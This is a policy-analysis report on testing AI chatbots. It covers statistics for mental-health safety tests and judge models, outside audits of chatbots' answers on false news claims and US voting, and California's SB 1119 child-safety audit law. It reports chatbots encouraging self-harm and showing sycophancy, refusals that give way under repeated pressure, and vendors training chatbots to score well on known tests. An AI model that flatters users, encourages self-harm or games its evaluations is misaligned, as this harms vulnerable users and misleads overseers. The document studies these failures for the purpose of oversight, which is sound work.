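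Most published tests are far too small to set such a limit. SAFE-Teen's 32,555 conversations come to about 900 for each chatbot under each set of instructions, so even with no failures, the test could only have ruled out failure rates above about 0.3%. SIM-VAIL had 90 conversations per chatbot, which with no failures would rule out rates above about 3%. The formula also holds only if the conversations are independent and resemble real users' conversations. Running the same 30 profiles a thousand times each would produce 30,000 conversations but represent only 30 kinds of user.

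Comparing two versions takes large numbers too. Suppose a chatbot fails in 1% of test conversations and an update doubles that to 2%. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, and at most a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none. The standard formula for the number of conversations per version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.02, the tester needs about 2,300 conversations per version. With 90 per version, as in SIM-VAIL, the tester could reliably detect only a much larger change, such as a rise from 10% to 26%. Detecting a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 would take about 235,000 conversations per version.

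A few hundred conversations can reveal a difference if they test hard cases like those OpenAI selects, but the failure rate in these cases is not an estimate of how often users encounter failures.

### When the judge is wrong

Clinicians could not read all 32,555 conversations, so the results depend on the judge model. High agreement with clinicians can overstate its reliability. SAFE-Teen's judge matched the clinicians' majority in 91% of comparisons, but most of these concerned whether a criterion applied to the conversation. Agreement on how well the chatbot had responded was 0.66 on the chance-corrected scale, based on only 58 comparisons. In SIM-VAIL, two judge models gave very similar scores, but they could both miss the same problems. The study's clinical check used conversations chosen as clearly good or bad, and one of its own psychiatrists evaluated the scores.

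Testers can reply that clinicians also disagree. In *K-Bench* (2026), another test with simulated patients, clinicians' ratings agreed in 89.4% of 22,816 pairs. Its judge followed the clinicians' shared standard more consistently than the clinicians agreed with each other. A judge that makes the same mistakes every time can still show whether a new version of the chatbot is better, as long as the mistakes don't depend on the version, but they might. In practice rounds for VERA-MH, clinicians' ratings were less consistent for chatbots that gave longer, more complex answers, so an update that changed only the style could affect the grades.

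A judge can also monitor conversations after release. ASTRA reads whole conversations between a user and a mental health chatbot and flags dangerous signs from either side. In *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, Szoke (2026) tested it on 100 conversations written by three clinicians. ASTRA caught every conversation in which the user showed signs of self-harm. It was less reliable at catching bad behaviour by the chatbot, which matters most in an audit of a chatbot. It recognised only 74% of the conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or responded badly to it, and 68% of those in which the chatbot was rude or otherwise inappropriate.

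When ASTRA did flag a bad response to self-harm, it was always right. In this collection, though, nearly a quarter of the conversations contained that fault, and in ordinary use the share would be much smaller. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful, and a judge catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
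| Not flagged | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flags are right, or about 9%. An operator that reported the raw number of flags would overstate the problem elevenfold. For half the flags to be right, the judge could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in a thousand. ASTRA's test was too small to show a rate that low, since its confidence interval allows for false alarms in up to 5% of conversations without the fault.

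A judge with these error rates is still useful if people check the conversations it flags, because reading 1,094 conversations is feasible and reading all 100,000 usually isn't. Reviewers would also need to read a random sample of the unflagged conversations to have any chance of finding the five harmful ones the judge missed.

### Whether simulated patients resemble real ones

Belli and colleagues warn that a language model may not capture the shame and internalised stigma that many people feel when they seek help. An early version of their simulated users talked about problems too openly. Clinicians rated a later version 4.1 out of 5 for realism, but clinicians in the study by Bentley and colleagues gave mixed ratings. In the study by Steenstra and colleagues, nine professionals and graduate students gave the simulated patients an average rating of 3.77 out of 5. They liked the accounts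 of the weeks between sessions best. One said that a patient talked "like a dramatic Disney movie", though she thought people might well write that way in a text chat.

Other studies have checked realism more directly. In *SimAI* (2026), 30 mental health professionals and trainees interviewed simulated patients and rated SimAI's as more authentic than those from competing methods. *K-Bench* compared its simulated patients' messages with 50 real conversations, but these came from studies that had excluded people at risk, the users who matter most for safety. In SAFE-Teen, clinicians, but no teenagers, judged whether the simulated teenagers sounded real.

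All these checks test whether a simulated patient seems plausible. The ratings can't show whether a chatbot that harms simulated patients also harms real ones, which a regulator would also want to know. Medical training has the same gap. Steenstra and colleagues report that no study has shown that assessments with actors playing patients can predict whether a trainee's real patients will get worse.

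The best argument for simulated users is that they can expose a fault without being typical. If a plausible message leads a chatbot to encourage self-harm, the chatbot has a dangerous weakness, whoever wrote the message. Realism matters much more when testers claim to know how often the fault occurs, or which of two chatbots will do less harm in ordinary use.

Real transcripts can fill part of the gap. *DelusionEval* uses conversations from people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Like OpenAI's replay method, it has the tested model write new replies to genuine messages, so it can't show how the conversation would have continued if the user had seen those replies. Each extract also has at most 20 messages, partly because longer ones are harder to anonymize.

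An operator can also examine real conversations with its chatbot. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of the researchers work. On published tests about suicide and self-harm, Ash failed 0.4% to 11.3% of the time. In the real conversations, clinicians found three mentions of self-harm that did not lead to crisis information, and no such case involving suicide. The researchers conclude that test sets greatly overstate the danger in actual use.

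They may be right, but the comparison is uneven. The published tests examined Ash's language model alone, while real users also had a separate system that detects risk and displays crisis contacts. The tests also used different definitions of failure. Clinicians read only the conversations that a judge model had flagged and the detection system had missed, so they never saw any that both missed. The sample is also smaller than it seems, because the judge flagged only about 800 of the 20,000 conversations as possibly concerning suicide or self-harm.

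### Training to a known test

Morrin, too, warns that a fixed set of questions loses its value once vendors train on it, and the same is true of China's prescribed test questions. Tests with simulated users are somewhat harder to train for, because the simulated users write new messages each time and a chatbot cannot pass by memorising answers. But a vendor can still train its chatbot on the same user profiles and reward it for good grades from the same judge. VERA-MH's code is public, and in early trials the leading models already scored close to the maximum.

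*TherapyGym* uses the same evaluators to grade therapy chatbots and to improve them. This corrects known faults efficiently, but a chatbot trained this way may learn to produce responses that the evaluators score highly, even when those scores are wrong. OpenAI's April 2025 update had a similar weakness, since users' approval helped both to train the model and to decide whether it was ready.

Even if a vendor trains a chatbot on a test only to get a better score, users benefit if it learns to ask directly about suicide whenever someone hints at it. To find out whether the improvement extends to conversations the chatbot wasn't trained on, an auditor can publish the rubric and some of the profiles, keep other profiles secret, and compare the scores. A chatbot that does well on the public profiles and badly on equally difficult secret ones has probably learned responses specific to the public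 ones. Mock and colleagues released their rubric and methods but withheld the full scenarios for a different reason, which was that some contain requests for suicide methods or disclosures of abuse.

Secret profiles also have to be replaced eventually, because the vendor can record the test conversations. To keep scores comparable when the profiles change, the auditor can test both the old and new versions of the chatbot on the new profiles, but only while the old version is still available. A regulator that wanted comparable results over several years could require vendors to keep old versions available for testing.

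### Harm that no single message contains

Turn-by-turn grading can detect a gradual change in the conversation, but it cannot measure the lost sleep and isolation a user may be experiencing while sending harmless-looking messages. Steenstra and colleagues come closest to testing for such effects, but they have to use a language model to invent what happens between sessions.

Transcripts of real people have limits too. Morrin points out that two users can write similar things in very different states of mind, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. He proposes studying people as well as text, for example by asking participants after a short conversation how certain they feel about a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it and how strongly they want to continue. Researchers could then follow up on their sleep and behaviour. Clinicians could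 also report suspected cases, and consenting patients could donate transcripts for researchers to link with health records.

Such studies would take far longer than an automated test and could not be repeated for every update. Operators already hold some relevant evidence, such as how long and how late at night people use their products. In the meantime, a regulator could request this evidence alongside the test results and ask what the operator does when someone's use rises sharply.

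## Repeated tests by outsiders: false news claims and voting information

Answers about news and voting are easier to grade than conversations about suicide, because testers can usually check them against a public record. Since 2024, journalists, broadcasters and election groups have repeatedly tested the same public chatbots without the vendors' help. They publish what they find, but vendors have no general duty to respond.

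### NewsGuard's false-claims audit

NewsGuard, a US company that rates the reliability of news sources, began auditing the leading chatbots in 2024, at first every month. According to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025), NewsGuard's analysts choose ten false claims spreading online for each round and give every chatbot three prompts about each claim, or 30 in total. The neutral prompt is a question about the claim, the leading prompt assumes the claim is true, and the malicious prompt is a request for help spreading it. According to The Decoder, the claims tested in August 2025 included one from a Russian influence operation, that the leader of Moldova's parliament had likened Moldovans to a flock of sheep.

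The analysts sort the answers into those that debunk the claim, those that repeat it, and those that decline to answer. NewsGuard's monthly "fail rate" combined the last two groups.

For a year NewsGuard published only averages, to encourage vendors to work with it. In September 2025 it published separate results for ten chatbots (NewsGuard, 2025). Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its answers, Gemini in 17%, and Microsoft's Copilot and Mistral's Le Chat in about 35%. Perplexity's rate rose from zero in August 2024 to 46%. NewsGuard gave each chatbot 30 prompts, so Claude and Gemini differed by two answers.

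Ordinary users probably see false claims much less often than these rates suggest, because every test prompt concerns a falsehood and a third of the prompts are malicious.

The audit is now quarterly. In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard again tested 11 chatbots on ten claims for the May edition, but readers have to fill in a form to get the results.

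For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), two NewsGuard researchers also worked with NPR to write 30 questions based on recent false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. NPR put the questions to popular chatbots and the largest search engines. The headline said the chatbots did "surprisingly well", but the article advised more caution about the AI summaries that some search engines show above their results.

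### Fewer refusals, more false answers

NewsGuard announced in September 2025 that the average fail rate had doubled in a year. That was true of false claims alone. Under the definition in its monthly reports, which also counted refusals, the fail rate had fallen from 49% to 35%:

| Answer | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
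| Repeated the claim | 18% | 35% |

Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that vendors had made their chatbots answer more prompts and given them web access. A chatbot that answers questions it used to decline will get some right and some wrong, so correct and false answers can both become more common. Web access also creates a risk that the chatbot will find the false claim on a site that propagandists set up for that purpose. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) calls the result a "structural tradeoff".

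The end of refusals accounts for only part of the increase. In August 2024 the chatbots answered 69% of prompts and gave false answers to 18%, so about 26% of their answers were false. If they had answered every prompt with the same accuracy, the false-claim rate would have risen from 18% to 26%. The other nine points must come from worse answers, harder claims, or a higher error rate on the kinds of questions chatbots used to decline.

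Refusals fell by 31 points and false answers rose by 17. Leaving aside the value of the extra correct answers, the change did more harm than good if a false answer does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a refusal (31 ÷ 17). A false answer about a voting deadline could do far more than 1.8 times the harm, because someone who gets no answer can still look the deadline up.

The doubling comes from comparing two single months. According to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), chatbots repeated false claims only 20% of the time that July, so a comparison with that month would have shown almost no increase since August 2024. The July round included one more chatbot, but that can't explain a jump of 15 points in a month. The overall fail rate had been 40% in June, when the claims concerned events such as the Israel-Iran war, and NewsGuard said that false reports had spread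 before accurate ones were available. The fall in refusals is more convincing, because refusals were already down to 5% in July.

### Broadcasters grade answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a broader study with the BBC. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. In June and July 2025, they checked each answer for any "significant issue", which a toolkit by the EBU and BBC defines as something that could materially mislead the user.

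An EBU-BBC study found at least one significant issue in 45% of AI assistants' answers, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. Poor sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, and included attributing false claims to a broadcaster. Major accuracy errors affected 20%, and some answers had both faults. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, which raised the average considerably. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

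The BBC published an earlier round in February 2025, in which 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant issues. ASIS reports that the rate was 37% in the BBC's part of the second round. This is a closer comparison than the overall 45%, which would be misleading because the second round covered many more countries and languages. The rate improved a lot in a few months, although easier questions could account for some of the change.

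### Voting questions before the 2026 midterms

In the autumn of 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had Dewey Digital, part of the consulting firm Dewey Square Group, test seven AI services on what US voters were asking. The services were ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. Dewey Digital took its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and applied them to 63 close races for Congress and governor. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that Dewey Digital had collected 151,872 answers by late October.

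In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9%, the mistake could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Claude, for instance, gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's report of 2 November.

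An error rate alone would not show differences in how often the services refuse to answer. They gave no usable answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

Other outsiders also tested election answers in 2026. The States United Democracy Center, which supports state election officials, put basic questions to ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries for States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections*. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covered a study by Forum AI, and Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, covered another study for Time. Their results range from no errors to more than a third:

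| Source | Products | What the testers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United Democracy Center | ChatGPT, Google AI | A checkable fact that was wrong | 0% |
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner | Seven services | A wrong or outdated fact about voting logistics | 13.9% |
| Nix | Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude | An incomplete or outdated answer about voting | Nearly a third |
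| Bloomberg Government | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok | At least one factual error on elections | Nearly 36% |

The products, questions and definitions all differ, so nobody can use these figures to tell whether chatbots improved during the year. The 0% also doesn't reflect omissions. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, and States United counted those answers as incomplete, not inaccurate.

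### The dispute over the developer interface

Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of its research through an API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had separately tested Claude through the API and on the web and found the answers comparable.

The objection has some merit, because Anthropic's protections for voters are partly outside the model. When someone asks about an election on Claude's website, a banner points them to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting service. A tester who receives only the model's text through the API doesn't see the banner. Anthropic also changed the product during the month of the test. In mid-October it announced that Claude would use official voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works, as The News International reported in *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms*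 (2026). Anthropic also recently updated the default instructions on Claude's website to improve its answers to people who want advice on how to vote.

None of this shows that Claude's web answers were more accurate. Earlier comparisons of the two channels found that using the API can make a chatbot look better or worse, depending on the model and the test. A banner also doesn't correct a wrong deadline in the answer below it. IFPG's internal comparison addresses the right question, but its value depends on how many voting questions it included and whether it came before or after the October changes. A stronger check would ask the same questions through both channels on the same days, have graders mark the answers without knowing the channel, and record separately whether the user saw a banner.

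Testing only the consumer product avoids this problem but is slow. The two researchers who ran States United's main round took about two months to gather 402 answers, using the free version of ChatGPT without logging in, and Google in a private browser window or through a prepared account. The problem also arose in 2024, when a project with about 50 experts tested five models' answers to voting questions through developer interfaces. The organisers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn't have all the answers* that answers from these interfaces don't always match those from the web chatbots.

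### What to keep fixed and what to replace

To compare two rounds, testers need to keep the channel, type of account, language, grading rules and treatment of refusals the same. The type of account matters because a chatbot's answers can depend on who is asking, as Hsu reported in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, citing work by researchers at MIT. Testers also need to separate ordinary prompts from adversarial ones, as the research group ISD did in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), with 15 ordinary voter questions and five adversarial ones for each of ten states.

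The vendor can still spoil the comparison by changing its product during a test. On about 2 February 2026, in the middle of States United's main round, Google began to answer many election questions with only a list of links. Before the change, 55.6% of its summaries had mentioned the state's official election site. The lists had no text that could mention the site or make a false statement. States United had also planned to test whether an account with a history of reading election-sceptic material got different answers. It collected all 79 of that account's answers on or after the day of the change, so it couldn't separate the effect of the account from the effect of the new format.

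States United's questions also changed between the two rounds. The error rate fell from 6.9% for Google and 8.2% for ChatGPT in autumn 2025 to zero in early 2026, but the first round used three questions in six states and the second used a longer list in three states. States United calls the improvement real, and it probably is, though we can't tell its size from these figures.

The individual questions have to change between rounds, or vendors can correct only the tested answers. This is fairly easy with voting questions, since fifty states, eight kinds of question and five ways to phrase each one would give 2,000 combinations. Testers could draw a new random sample for each round, so that the average difficulty stays about the same but vendors can't predict the selection. They would have to update the correct answers whenever a state changes its rules. Preparing for such a test would also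 help voters, because a chatbot could pass only by giving correct dates and procedures across the whole country.

News is harder to test because testers can't draw next month's false claims from an existing pool. If they reuse old claims, chatbots can find the fact-checks published since. NewsGuard keeps the number of claims and the styles of prompt constant but replaces the claims each round, which prevents vendors from preparing but lets the difficulty vary. It could reduce this variation by using more claims and by keeping the mix of topics and the age of the claims constant. Ranking chatbots within one round is more reliable than tracking their scores over time, because every chatbot in a round is tested on the same claims.

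Graders can also be wrong about what is true. In October 2026 the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted fabricating survey data. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that the firm's polls had appeared in chatbots' answers about 15 races. Major poll aggregators, including The New York Times, had used the polls too, so a careful grader in September might have marked those answers as well sourced. Testers who keep the full answers can regrade them when such facts come out.

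### The testers' interests and the vendors' corrections

NewsGuard sells data that AI companies use to train their models and build safeguards, so it has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots handle news badly. The broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, and they graded how chatbots treated the broadcasters' own reporting. The EBU (2025) is pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity and wants to repeat the research on a rolling basis. IFPG's questions about attacks on candidates covered only attacks on Democrats, and the head of Dewey Digital hopes to learn lessons for future "AI strategies". These interests don't make the results wrong, but they are a good reason for testers to publish their questions, answers and grades after each round, when vendors can no longer use them to prepare for it.

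Vendors have sometimes left known errors in place. In January 2024, experts rated 51% of the answers five models gave to voting questions as inaccurate. When testers repeated the questions in mid-March, the rate was 52%, according to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies Fail to Address Problems With Inaccurate Election Information*. Meta's Llama 2 again invented a service for voting by text message and explained how to use it.

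In 2026, Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers on elections, and Anthropic added the voting data and new instructions. It is unclear how much outside tests prompted these changes. Anthropic announced its new data source before IFPG published the October error rates, and had been working on election safeguards since earlier in the year.

Vendors also dispute whether the tests reflect real use. NPR had posed as three different voters and asked five chatbots to recommend candidates in New York. All five refused at first, but when NPR said the voter was in a hurry and kept asking, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to two of the three voters. OpenAI said that an experiment designed to elicit a particular response was not representative. Anthropic said that users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude during one week in September.

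Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reported that about 0.51% of conversations in a recent week were about elections or voting. The share rose to more than 5% on Election Day, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The same report found that people were much more likely to want help choosing in judicial races and ballot measures, where other information is often scarce. Outside testers can show that a chatbot's refusal gives way under pressure, but they need the vendor's data to know how many voters applied that pressure.

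## California: independent child safety audits of companion chatbots

California's Adam's Law (SB 1119), named after Adam Raine, will require large operators of companion chatbots to have an independent auditor examine their child safety measures every two years. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 10 September 2026 along with 12 other bills on children's online safety. The law gives auditors a legal right to some of the operators' records, but only to check how companion chatbots treat children. The groups that test chatbots on news and voting cannot see the companies' records.

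### From a veto to Adam's Law

California passed its first companion chatbot law, SB 243, in 2025. Early versions required outside audits, but legislators removed them after companies objected to the cost and the loss of secrecy, according to a letter from TechNet, a technology trade group, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law requires operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, stating how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year and describing their protocols for suicidal users (CalMatters, *SB 243*, 2025).

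The referral counts will be hard to interpret. A rise could mean that a chatbot detects danger more often, or that more of its users are in danger. A yearly total could also include many conversations like Adam Raine's, in which the chatbot made repeated referrals, without showing that anything had gone wrong.

In the same year, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred operators from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He feared that the bill could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on children's use. The fear had some basis, because testing cannot show that a chatbot is incapable of a harmful reply, and a cautious operator might therefore have excluded children altogether. In his veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, Newsom promised to work with legislators on another bill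 in 2026.

OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, then tried to go directly to voters. In January 2026 they merged two competing ballot measures into one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act (Common Sense Media, 2026). The alliance was surprising because OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill backed by the group, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. The measure included audits, but other advocates objected to a company helping to write its own rules, and Children Now found "numerous loopholes" in it. The sponsors halted the campaign, and legislators used the measure's framework for SB 1119.

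The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 69 to 4. OpenAI supported it. O'Leary, the company's vice president for global policy, wrote to Newsom that further study during implementation would bring opportunities "to improve key provisions", so OpenAI may seek changes before the first audits.

### Which operators must have an audit

SB 1119 uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which excludes customer service bots, video game characters and standalone voice assistants. But the Assembly committee read the definition as covering general assistants, and so did TechNet, which opposed the bill.

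Under SB 1119, an operator is anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California. Universities that offer one only for education are exempt, as are organisations that offer one only to their own staff. Most of the duties, including the audit, apply only to operators that allow users under 18.

From 2027, parents will be able to set a child's age bracket on a phone or computer, and apps will receive it. An operator must either use such age signals or give every user the protections meant for children. If it excludes children, it only has to check ages and explain on its website how it does so. Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18 after several lawsuits, so it could avoid the audit for as long as it keeps the ban. A child who got past its age check would then be using a product that no auditor had examined for child safety.

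Until 2032, the audit requirement exempts operators whose gross revenue was under $500 million in the previous calendar year. OpenAI and Google earn far more, but many makers of dedicated companion apps probably earn less, even though their products are designed for the relationships that worried legislators. Exempt companies must still assess risks and protect children. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, had argued that the cost of audits would fall disproportionately on its members.

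The duties start in stages:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | SB 1119 takes effect |
| 1 July 2027 | Risk assessments, most protections for children and SB 243's yearly reports begin |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for the Attorney General to open a public complaint system |
| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for existing operators' first audits |
| 1 January 2032 | The revenue exemption ends |

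### A risk assessment before release

From July 2027, an operator must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The assessment must cover physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, serious invasions of privacy, and illegal discrimination. The operator must then take reasonable steps to reduce any risks it finds, and document them.

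The assessment must summarise the methods and results of "any evaluation" of each harm. Operators must name the public benchmarks and research they used and any child safety experts they consulted. They must also justify relying only on public benchmarks, if they did so, which is a sensible precaution against training a chatbot to pass a known test.

Operators otherwise choose their own tests. SB 1119 sets no minimum number or length of conversations and no failure rate that would stop a release. An operator could evaluate its chatbot using only single questions. Operators also do not have to publish the assessment or send it to the state.

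The June 2026 version of the bill would have required a yearly assessment that used data from actual use and considered children's known vulnerabilities and the differences between age groups. Legislators removed these requirements in August. In the final law, psychological harm counts only if it is severe and foreseeable and would affect "a reasonable child". A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called this standard nearly impossible to apply, because children differ so much in development and resilience. The standard could also favour operators, who could argue, for example, that reassurance which feeds the compulsions of a child with obsessive-compulsive disorder would not harm a reasonable child.

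The operator decides first whether a change is material enough to count as a substantial modification, and a prosecutor could challenge that decision only after learning of the change.

### When an audit is due

An operator that already offers a companion chatbot must complete its first audit by 1 January 2029. An operator that enters the market later must complete its first audit before launch, when there are no real conversations to examine. After that, operators need an audit every two years. They also need one before releasing a substantial modification, but only if their own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. A single audit can cover several comparable chatbots, and an audit for another law can count if its scope is substantially similar.

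The extra audit could delay releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 even though it scored worse on self-harm. If a risk assessment for children showed a similar decline after 2029, the operator would have to wait for an auditor.

ChatGPT's April 2025 update would not have triggered an extra audit, because OpenAI had not tested it for sycophancy. An operator that tests less is less likely to find an increased risk and therefore to face an extra audit. Legislators could have avoided this incentive to test less by keeping the 17 August version, which required an audit before every substantial modification. But for a product that changes every month or two, that requirement would have led to almost constant audits or long disputes over which changes were substantial.

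### Two versions of the audit rules

SB 1119 contains two versions of section 21814, which sets out the audit rules. Legislators wrote both because they did not yet know whether AB 1405, a separate bill to regulate AI auditors, would become law. The first applies only if AB 1405 does not take effect by 1 January 2027, and the second only if it does.

The second version will apply. AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, so AB 1405 should take effect on 1 January 2027, the last day that meets the condition. Auditors do not have to register under AB 1405 until 2029, but a law can take effect before all its duties begin.

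Readers can easily pick the wrong version because the official summary at the start of SB 1119 describes a lead auditor certifying the results "under penalty of perjury", which only the first version requires. Under AB 1405, the auditor instead signs and dates a statement that the audit followed that law's requirements.

The first version also has rules on auditors' independence, and would have required the report to list the audit staff and disclose any conflicts of interest. AB 1405 replaces most of the independence rules. It does not repeat the explicit ban on auditor fees that depend on the result, but its general ban on financial interests that impair independence would probably cover them.

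### An audit of policies and records

SB 1119 defines a child safety audit as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, and systems" that an operator needs to comply. The auditor reports whether the operator has set up suitable policies and practices and followed them. The report must describe the measures against each risk, the records of any tests of those measures, and any material departures from the law. It must also assess whether the operator has put senior staff in charge of the controls and given them enough authority.

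This is a compliance audit, so the auditor does not have to test the chatbot. The operator must provide all the documents the auditor reasonably needs, but the law does not mention access to the model or to a test account. The operator can also require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Auditors may test the chatbot themselves, for example by sending messages from a child's account to see whether the crisis protocol offers the right help, but an auditor who only read the operator's test records could still meet the requirements.

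Those records matter because many of the rules concern what the chatbot writes. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest in a child, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or flattering more than the context warrants. By default, operators must switch off notifications and memory of past conversations, and limit children to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings.

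For 16- and 17-year-olds, an operator can leave memory on if it has "effective guardrails" against the gradual weakening of its safety measures. Legislators evidently knew that safety measures can weaken over long conversations. An auditor can hardly judge whether the guardrails are effective without results from long test conversations, but nobody is required to run such tests.

SB 1119 expressly requires only one test, which covers the interface. By January 2028, and every two years after that, operators must test with representative groups of children and parents whether people can find and use the safety features. This test is useful, but it cannot show how the chatbot replies to a child in distress.

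A compliance audit can still reveal things that outside tests cannot. Because the rules cover flattery, an auditor examining ChatGPT under them in April 2025 would have asked how OpenAI checked for it and learned that the company had no test for it. An audit would be much weaker if the operator had a test that gave misleading results, because the records would look complete.

### Who sees the results

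The auditor gives the full report to the operator. Within 30 business days, the operator must send a summary to the Attorney General. A responsible officer attests that the summary is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. Within 90 days of receiving the report, the operator must also publish a "high-level summary" on its website.

The Attorney General can obtain the full report only "for cause", a phrase that SB 1119 does not define. The operator then has another 30 business days to hand it over and may remove trade secrets and private information if it explains why. The report is confidential once the Attorney General has it, but the state can use it to enforce the law.

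The Attorney General therefore depends at first on a summary written by the company being examined. If the summary omits a problem, the Attorney General may see no reason to ask for more, though other sources could provide one. Operators must set up a public system for reporting incidents, and the Attorney General must open one for consumer complaints by 2028. An operator that learns that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its chatbot must keep the relevant records for at least three years.

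AB 1405 requires auditors to describe the limits of each audit, including gaps in the evidence or their access. This description could be the most useful part of the report for a regulator, because it would show whether the auditor had seen enough to reach a conclusion. But SB 1119 does not require the operator's summary to include these limits.

The process is also slow enough that an operator could replace the audited version of its chatbot before the Attorney General reads the full report. If the operator used all the time allowed, the Attorney General would wait at least 12 weeks after the audit for the report, even with an immediate request. The findings on staffing and procedures would probably still be relevant.

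### Penalties and lawsuits

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. If a faulty safeguard affected 100,000 Californian children, the maximum for a single negligent violation would be $500 million. The maximum for a missed audit is much less certain because SB 1119 does not specify which children count as affected. An operator could argue that the missed audit affected none, while a prosecutor could count every child who used the chatbot.

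The Attorney General can ask a court to order an operator to change its chatbot, but cannot order the change directly. Local prosecutors can seek penalties but not such orders.

Families can sue if a child suffers actual harm because an operator broke the rules on crisis protocols, usage reminders, default settings, notices that the chatbot is an AI, or harmful replies. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000. Families cannot sue under SB 1119 over a missed audit or risk assessment. An audit report might still help them, because the confidentiality rule covers the copy submitted to the Attorney General, and a court might order the operator to produce its own copy.

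The broader 17 August version let families sue over any violation that caused one of the four harms and seek punitive damages. Legislators narrowed this on 28 August. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had contacted Newsom, but Gizmodo reported that it was unclear what role, if any, he had played in the changes.

Under the final text, when a chatbot detects a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the operator can give the child a direct connection to a crisis line instead of alerting a parent. The operator must notify a parent, where practicable, once it knows that the child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations. Some news coverage overstates the duty to warn parents. Lecher, for example, writes that an operator must alert parents if its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

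Operators may also challenge the rules on harmful replies as limits on free speech. The Assembly committee's staff believe the state can restrict the output of an AI operating on its own. In Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death, a Florida judge rejected Character.AI's free speech defence, but the parties later settled, so no higher court ruled on it. If a court struck down the rules on harmful replies, the audit requirement could survive, but auditors would check compliance with fewer rules.

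### What changed between June and August

Legislators rewrote the audit rules twice in the summer of 2026. CalMatters (2026) has the successive texts:

| | 25 June | 17 August | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| First audit | 180 days after the Attorney General issues rules | July 2027 | January 2029 |
| Frequency | Every year | Every two years | Every two years |
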